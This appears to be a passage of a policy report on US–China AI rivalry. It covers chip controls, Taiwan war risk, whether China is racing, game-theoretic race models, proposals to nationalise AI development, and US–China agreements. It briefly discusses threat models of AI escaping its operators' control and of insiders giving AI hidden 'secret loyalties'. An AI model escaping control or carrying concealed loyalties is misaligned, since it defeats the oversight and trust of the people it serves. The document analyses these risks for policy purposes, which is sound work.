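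A lead of three to eight months is probably too short to matter much unless there is an intelligence explosion, when extra chips might let the leader get further ahead quickly. But an intelligence explosion would also make the controls most dangerous, because Beijing would have much more reason to fear the lead and to consider cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan.

### Can controls and cooperation go together?

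The Cairo Review argues that American policy has prevented progress on international rules for AI safety, which can't work without China. Others think a country can withhold its most sensitive technology and still cooperate where both sides benefit. The Cold War gives this view some support. From about 1950, America and its allies used a committee called CoCom to withhold a long list of machines and computers from the Soviet Union. The list was still in force in 1972, when the two superpowers signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences.

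Recent events also suggest that controls don't rule out cooperation. On 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence and agreed to extend their trade truce. When Beijing has broken off talks on shared dangers, it has usually cited Taiwan. It suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit and, in July 2024, nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island.

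But "minimum guardrails" may require little of either country, and promising to discuss safety is much easier than promising to stop building. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that both leaders said they wanted stable relations but left the chip dispute unresolved. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Controls seem compatible with modest cooperation, but they may be a larger obstacle to an agreement that would fix China's computing power at a lower level than America's, because Beijing would then be accepting the controls as permanent.

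America could make the controls less alarming without dropping them. It could describe them as limits on particular military or dangerous uses, and say what would lead it to relax them. It could also leave Chinese companies free to buy ordinary chips from Taiwan, which would preserve some of the silicon shield.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Expert opinion is only a rough guide to the risk of war over Taiwan. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters, and about 65% thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. Someone who thought war was 55% likely and someone certain of it would both have agreed, so the 65% is not an estimate of the chance of war. American intelligence agencies were less worried about the near future, judging in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade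 in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

China could blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. In a CSIS survey published in 2024, most American and Taiwanese experts thought China could blockade or quarantine the island, but only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could invade successfully. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so a blockade could cut the West off from its chips without damaging any factories. Beijing could also lift a blockade later, which might make it more tempting than an invasion if the aim were to slow American AI.

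None of these estimates isolates the effect of chip policy. The rise in the Atlantic Council's figure can't be attributed to the controls, because Taiwan had also elected a president whom Beijing calls a separatist, and China had held two large exercises around the island. If the true chance of war over ten years were 20%, and the controls made war a tenth more likely, they would add two percentage points. They might equally reduce the chance by two points. No survey would detect a change that small. But one forum user in 2022 would have given up Taiwan to avoid an increase a twentieth as large, 0.1 percentage points, in the risk of nuclear war, although most wars over Taiwan might stay non-nuclear.

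## Is China racing, and does talk of a race start one?

Chinese leaders would have the most reason to fight over Taiwan's chips if they thought they were losing a race to superintelligence. American politicians in both parties say there is a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). It is less clear that China's government is racing.

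### What Beijing has planned and paid for

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. China's plans since then have mostly been about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer reports. Its goal is to spread AI across 90% of the economy by 2030.

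*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter. The plan's only statement on AGI is that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less momentous than the English one. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that a country can do very well out of even if it comes second.

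Beijing has pressing reasons to care about AI adoption. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19%, and domestic demand is weak. Robots and cheap software could ease the shortage of workers, regardless of who builds the first superintelligence.

Funding for Chinese AI also looks smaller. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award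 winner, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China is not racing. They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers were unconvinced that AGI was close, and that China's leaders had not made it a national goal. They also pointed to the government's support for open models. Letting anyone download some of the country's best models would be an odd choice for a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

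Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view in October 2026, partly because they did not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. There has been a little secrecy, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

A shortage of chips could also explain much of this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Their modest spending may therefore reflect their limited means more than their aims. But a government desperate to reach superintelligence first would have let in the 600,000 or so H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest with its own chips, but it isn't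 behaving as though it expects the contest to end in a year or two.

### Where the race story came from

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main work on the subject is "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book. It concerns the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and means to turn victory into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the same argument and adds that the real race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American.

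In *When the chips are down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim looked at how technology companies have used the story. They traced it through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, along with the policies that the companies wanted. Liu set out much of the material in Transformer:

- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
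- Scale AI's Alexandr Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

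Companies have also used the idea of a race with China to argue both for and against restricting chip sales. Anthropic says America must restrict them to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The idea of a race is therefore little help in choosing between these policies.

This is good evidence that the story of a race is useful to companies, but the warning could be true even if companies profit from it. A history of lobbying doesn't show how worried officials would have been without it. Senior Biden officials told Axios privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first, so some of them clearly believed the story. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations the article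 describes as shaping Biden's policy.

In *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the congressional commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project within days of its release. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found little in the commission's report to support this. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, a large defence contractor.

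### The best case that China is racing, or soon will be

Critics of the idea of an AI race tend to compare China's government with America's companies. But the US government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. If America counts as racing because its companies are, then what Chinese companies are doing is relevant too.

Several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI or something beyond it. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself and trying to close the gap with Anthropic. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI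 scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet think much about superintelligence.

The government could also change course quickly. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment, roughly $140 billion. None of this is specific to AGI, but the chips, software and money would help Beijing if it decided to race.

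China could also wait until late to decide whether to race. VandeHei notes that Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models on a fraction of the investment. BloombergNEF estimates that China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as America over the next five years. With these advantages, China can follow closely, copy what works and wait to see whether superintelligence is real. Washington would have trouble distinguishing this from a race already under way.

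China's official plans don't rule out a secret project, since nobody would describe one in a five-year plan. But such a project would need a very large number of chips, and China's public companies already want more than they can get.

A sign of change came in mid-November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect, and could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Only two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China's leaders were not alarmed by rogue AI and worried most about AI turning against the regime.

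The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. Even if it reflects the leadership's thinking, it is not purely good news for peace, because leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have more reason to fear losing control of their own AI and more reason to fear that America will reach one first.

China's government does not seem to be racing to build superintelligence at the end of 2026. But some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government has the means to back them if it decides to race.

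### One payoff and a question of trust

Whether America should hold back depends on why each side would race, as well as on what China is doing now. Critics of racing describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it fears the other will. If it is instead a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

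The two are almost the same game. In the table below, the numbers are invented, higher is better, and *r* is what a country gets by racing alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 4 each | America 0, China *r* |
| **America races** | America *r*, China 0 | 2 each |

Suppose *r* is 5. If China holds back, America gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for America either way, and China faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both held back.

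Now suppose *r* is 3. Racing is still better if China races, but holding back is better if China does too. America has to guess. Let *p* be the chance, in America's view, that China holds back:

- Holding back is worth 4*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*.

Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above two-thirds. Changing one payoff from 5 to 3 makes the better choice depend on how much a side trusts its rival, which made no difference before.

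America needs less trust in China as winning alone gets worse. If *r* were 3.9, America would need to be about 95% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself, but if *r* were 2, 50% would be enough. Some trust is always necessary in this table, because holding back while the other side races is the worst result.

Aschenbrenner and critics such as Katzke and Futerman disagree mostly about *r*. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI, avoid a war and keep its democracy will put *r* above 4, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its AI, or China to attack just before the race ends, will put it lower.

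This also limits how far evidence about China can support American restraint. If *r* is 3, learning that Beijing isn't racing is a good reason for America to hold back. If *r* is 5, the same news makes racing look better, because America can expect to win and get 5 instead of 2. Ó hÉigeartaigh could therefore be completely right about China and still not persuade a committed supporter of racing.

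### When does RAND's model give a prisoner's dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out where payoffs like these might come from. Their model has two identical countries, one of which will build AGI first and get *A*, while the other gets *B*. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. If only one country hurries, the other still has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

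The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

A country's gain from hurrying alone is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If this gain is larger than the danger, both countries hurry. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives a country's expected payoffs for two values of *c*.

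| Cost of the danger | Both careful | Both hurry | Hurries alone | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Hurrying is always better if the loss is 1, but if the loss is 3, a country should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be, the same figure as before.

But hurrying remains the best reply to a country that hurries, however large *c* gets, because in the model a second country that joins the race adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues describe *c* as the cost of a risky AGI, but their payoff table applies all of it to both countries whenever either one hurries, even if the careful country finishes first. They list this fixed cost among the assumptions that later work could change.

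The result changes greatly if the countries instead suffer the loss *c* only when the winner is one that hurried. A careful country would then sometimes spare everyone that loss by winning. In the example, being careful would be the best choice even against a country that hurries, as long as *c* was above 8.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Countries earn ordinary profits from AI before AGI arrives, and careful development may earn more than a hasty push for AGI. In the example with a cost of 1, both countries hurry if they choose only once. But if they choose every year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, both can stay careful as long as doing so earns each of them at least about 0.11 a year more than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1.

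This may describe China's position fairly well. A government that thinks AGI is distant, and expects large benefits from putting today's AI into factories, has little reason to race. If it decided that AGI was near, it could start racing without becoming any more hostile.

### When could a country pause alone?

Roussel and colleagues apply their 15% risk of catastrophe only if the country that reaches superintelligence first was itself racing, so pausing can be the best response even to a rival that races.

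They measure the harm of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two countries that are exactly level, their formulas give the following thresholds for how harmful a catastrophe must be before pausing is the better choice.

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
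| Loser gets 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first figure in each row, both countries race. Between the two figures, they face a trust dilemma. Above the second, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. A smaller prize for the winner also makes pausing more attractive, as it did in Tan's model.

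A country that is far enough ahead may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the one behind gambles on catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Something like this could happen if America used part of its lead to work on safety and China didn't stop.

The weak point is their notion of a pause. They describe it as temporarily halting and present the result as a case for a moratorium, but the paused country in their model keeps some chance of winning. On the assumptions in the first row of the table, it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time. If that chance were zero, racing would always be the best reply to racing, however terrible a catastrophe might be, because pausing would no longer prevent anything. The result therefore supports careful development better than it supports stopping. A case for one country stopping alone would need an assumption the model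 leaves out, such as a lower risk of catastrophe when only one country races.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would push them towards a pause. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. The *Qiushi* article is more useful evidence of Beijing's views than a poll of Americans.

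### How talk could start a race

In a trust dilemma, talk of a race can lead a country to race just by changing what it expects its rival to do. In the earlier simple table, with *r* at 3, suppose American leaders think China is 75% likely to hold back. Holding back is worth 3 to them and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then, although China has done nothing and neither country's preferences have changed, a widely read report convinces them that the figure is 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race.

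Chinese leaders can make the same calculation. When Americans say they are in a race, Beijing has less reason to expect them to hold back. If Beijing then speeds up, the Americans will conclude that they were right. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a series of Cambridge essays published in June 2026 warned that the race story is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

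Talk can also change *r*. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that racing alone brings large gains, while a warning that AI may escape its makers suggests the opposite. Someone who wants both governments to hold back should therefore care about what each expects victory to bring, as well as how much they trust each other.

There is little direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese policy. One example comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington released its action plan, *Winning the Race*. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Talk of a race could plausibly do harm this way, by weakening those in Beijing who argue for caution, but this is one person's remark.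 The Cairo Review said in 2025 that Chinese officials knew the American theory of decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications.

Americans have talked about an AI race with China for eight or nine years, and there is still no sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Beijing may discount what American politicians say. It would be more likely to respond to American actions such as restricting chip exports and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

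Competition between American companies limits how much gentler language could achieve. They would be in a hurry even if China did not exist. If the president stopped talking about a race, Beijing would still have to judge how likely America was to hold back, and the companies' behavior would give it little reason to think restraint likely. Trump and Xi's agreement on guardrails in November may have made restraint seem slightly more likely. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

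If China really were racing, staying quiet would deprive American officials of information they need. But warnings can describe what particular Chinese companies and ministries are doing without announcing a race between two nations, much as Sourbut urged in 2023. A useful one would be "Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion and says it wants superintelligence." Saying "China is racing us to AGI" adds a claim about the Chinese government's intentions that the evidence doesn't yet support, and Beijing may take it as a statement of America's own intentions.

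## Would nationalising AI development raise or lower the danger?

Beijing would learn more from a US government takeover of American AI companies than from anything American politicians say about an AI race. Some people who want America to lead favour some form of takeover because they doubt that startups can protect superintelligence from spies. Critics think a takeover would alarm China and give too few people too much power.

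State control can take several forms. Under full nationalisation, the government would own the companies and employ their researchers. A single government-led project could leave the companies private but pool their chips and staff. In a close partnership, companies would keep building rival models, while the government bought from them, helped guard their secrets and perhaps decided which models they could release. Most of the argument is about the single project.

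### Aschenbrenner's government project

*IV. The Project*, in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), is mainly a forecast. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no government would let a startup develop superintelligence alone. The project needn't involve literal nationalisation. The Pentagon might work with AI companies as it does with Boeing, or the leading laboratories might "voluntarily" merge. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

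He also thinks this is the best of several bad options, mostly because of security. To withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, a laboratory would have to vet its staff thoroughly, watch them constantly and protect its data centres from physical attack. He doubts that a private company could do this without the government.

He also worries that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff's help if AI had already replaced most of them. America has long experience of keeping its armed forces under civilian control, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

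Finally, a single project could use every available chip to widen the lead over China, then give up some of that lead to work on safety without losing customers to an American competitor. This would solve a problem with the case for a lead, which is that companies racing each other have little reason to slow down.

Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would run the AI project well. Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he wants to avoid repeating that, for example by having the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

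*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that he pictures AGI as one all-powerful machine. If AGI is more like electricity, an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. That may well be true of today's AI, but theft would still be a worry, because a spy who copied a very capable general model could adapt it to military uses.

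### What became of the commission's "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", but it proposed fairly ordinary means. The forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* highlighted the main one. Congress would authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, an arrangement closer to a partnership than to the original Manhattan Project.

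The commission can only advise, and two years later Congress has not created the programme. The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and described as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It applies AI to government scientific data, and its stated purpose is to speed up research rather than build AGI.

### One Western project or several?

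In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined whether to centralise Western AGI development. MacAskill and Ord commented on drafts. Hadshar and Davidson treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American". They define centralising as merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its abilities.

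A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could take more care. But Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be modest. Teams inside the project might still compete, and a government could restrain several companies by regulating them. Competition can also help safety when companies look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible.

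They find the effect on the race with China unclear, because it depends on how China responds. Suppose, using invented figures, that America is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 31 months away. Pooling the American companies' chips cuts America's time to 18 months. If China's pace doesn't change, America's lead grows from seven months to 13, enough for a six-month pause. But if China starts its own national project and cuts its time by a third, to just under 21 months, the lead shrinks to less than three. In this example, pooling the chips widens the lead only if China cuts its time by less than about a fifth.

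America might not save six months either, because a government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. If the government had set up the project to beat China, its leaders would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

China might also try to slow America down, and Davidson and Hadshar give a blockade of Taiwan as an example. They don't develop the example, but the project would need huge numbers of new chips, most of them from Taiwan, and its launch would show Beijing that Washington considered AGI decisive. Merging laboratories and moving their staff behind better security would take time, so China's motive to act could be strong early on, when the project had alarmed it but had not yet made America much stronger.

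The effect on security is also uncertain. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has a working copy of the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but China would try harder and sooner to break in. The project might also be much bigger than the companies it replaced, so more people could leak. In the comments, Hadshar imagined a crash programme with 1,000 staff replacing three companies with 100 each. Davidson and Hadshar expect centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China.

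Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. When several projects compete, each has a commercial reason to sell good AI to everyone else, and its rivals have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would be closely tied to the president, and a small group might more easily give its AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards that group's interests. Congress could require the project to sell access and accept outside checks, but they ask what would stop the project from ignoring these requirements once it was powerful enough.

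For this reason their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they stress how unsure they are. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many people's estimates. They doubt that this risk outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but accept that it might. In the comments they add that even a much higher estimate would not clearly favour centralising. They also think the quality of a single project, or of the regulation of several, probably matters more than the number of projects.

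### Replies from readers

The best argument in the comments for a single project comes from a reader who compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls represent AIs that nobody can control. If each project has a 5% chance of drawing a bad ball and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of five projects draws one is about 23%. The reader thinks a good AI could not undo the harm from a bad one, because destruction is easier than defence.

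Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer, by sharing a way to control AI or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. Davidson expects this to be the larger effect for the next few years, but thinks the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that might end the world. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because companies that train their models in similar ways may all miss the same flaw. Each additional project would therefore add less danger than the urn implies, but also less chance of finding a solution.

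The same reader used invented numbers to argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing from one central project, but a 33% chance with each of three separate ones, they have about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. Hadshar answered that each project only needs to be secure enough, and expected that the American government could strongly protect between two and five. If so, the government could deal with Aschenbrenner's main worry without merging the projects.

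Another objection was that Davidson and Hadshar had compared a more capable central project with less capable separate ones. At the same level of capability, China should want to steal the weights just as much no matter who owned them, and a central project would guard them better. Davidson replied that China would react to the decision to centralise itself, because a government that pools all its resources to get AGI quickly shows how much it thinks AGI is worth. The reader found this plausible but pointed out that a government might centralise to make AI safe. Hadshar thought this motive much less likely, given how much Americans already talked about beating China.

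Several readers expected a central project to be slow, and some liked it for that reason. It would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. Aschenbrenner wants nearly the opposite from a government project. A slow one would lose the lead he wants it to protect, unless China slowed down too.

Davidson has since become more worried about racing between companies, and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. Another compromise is to limit a single project to pre-training and safety tests, and require it to share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would end domestic racing during the most dangerous stage and leave the project with less power. But it would do little to reassure China, which would still see America concentrating its computing power in one place.

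### What would Beijing infer?

A single state project, with vetted staff, guarded sites and a large secret budget, would look like a weapons programme from abroad, but Beijing may already see American companies in much the same way. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military writers treated DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American power. That evidence comes from Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, which used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study the reaction to AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, unveiled in 2016. To estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of similar cases that AlphaGo did not affect.

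Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in Chinese military publications on AI, and calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China. Publications are evidence of interest rather than of weapons, and AlphaGo is only one case. Still, because a private company built AlphaGo, the study gives some reason to doubt that keeping AI companies private does much to reassure Beijing.

Nationalising the companies could still make a difference. If a board game could prompt that reaction, a national effort to build superintelligence would probably prompt a much stronger one. Chinese officials who assume that Washington *could* use the companies' AI would then also know that Washington had made AGI a national goal.

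The US government has moved closer to the AI companies without taking them over. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In June 2026, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of AI companies, Trump suggested partial government ownership (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The next month Altman reportedly suggested that leading companies might give the government 5% of their shares (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake of that size would give the government income but very little control. Asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

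The "Super Intelligence Force" sounds much more like a state project than it is. Trump announced it in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It is a task force that will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). But the director of national intelligence leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). A Chinese analyst who saw only the name and the intelligence chief in charge could easily mistake it for something more threatening.

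Some Americans want state control for reasons that have little to do with China. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs shouldn't own a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had objected a few months earlier that people make the same case for central control in every major technological revolution. Beijing might find a takeover alarming even if Washington acted only to restrain the companies.

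A state project would at least give China one party to negotiate with. A president who ran it could order a pause or let inspectors in without having to win over several companies or fight them in court. But state control would also make the commitment problem worse, because the same president could order the military to use whatever the project built, while a private owner can sometimes refuse.

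Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Chinese officials could take the dispute as evidence that American companies are more independent than they had thought. They could also conclude that companies can refuse the government's demands only until it decides to punish them.

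The government could provide strong security for a few private companies and hold legal power to stop dangerous training runs. This would provide much of what Aschenbrenner wants and probably alarm Beijing less than a merger. He doubts that regulators could keep up with an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. If he is right, Washington may take control in a hurry, just when China has most reason to fear it. A government project is therefore worth planning for, even if one opposes it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for AGI development under direct American government control.

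## Could the United States and China agree on limits and check them?

A US president who ran a single AI project could promise China to slow it down. Each government would then want evidence that the other had slowed. Proposals for agreements range from an emergency hotline to a worldwide halt. A country would lose almost nothing if its rival ignored the hotline, but it could lose the AI race if it stopped building advanced AI while its rival secretly continued.

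### From a hotline to a halt

The smallest proposals leave both countries free to build what they like. With an incident hotline, one government could warn the other that an AI system had escaped its operators' control, or explain that a runaway program had launched a cyberattack without orders. The two governments could also exchange methods for testing dangerous models.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst saw that the intelligence was baseless. A hotline might have kept a boarding from escalating, though it wouldn't have caught the chatbot's mistake.

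Other proposals would limit only the most dangerous development. In *The intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) suggests that the United States stop frontier development for a month at the start of an intelligence explosion and hold an international convention. Technical benchmarks would define that start, and a panel of experts would judge when AI had met them. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before the worst dangers, but late enough that delegates can use advanced AI to help them deliberate. The delegates would discuss questions such as how to keep democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police, who may claim resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have.

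A month's pause would shorten a seven-month American lead by about a seventh, which is a modest loss. But a month isn't long to write treaties. Delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in 1945, even though they started from a draft that the great powers had largely agreed on. The convention would probably work only if governments had settled most of the terms beforehand. It would also require other countries to pause in a way that America could verify.

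The nonprofit AI Futures Project published a much longer plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do instead, which it calls Plan A. Under the plan, America and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and monitor each other's data centres, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, says that audited sites would hold 98.5% of AI chips. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment.

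Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The main benefit of the slowdown is that neither country would have to neglect safety for fear that the other was about to do the same.

A joint project would require more cooperation. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Countries that built the most advanced AI together would have less reason to fear each other's laboratories. They would still have to decide who controlled the result, and any government that seized the consortium's site could end up with the world's only superintelligence.

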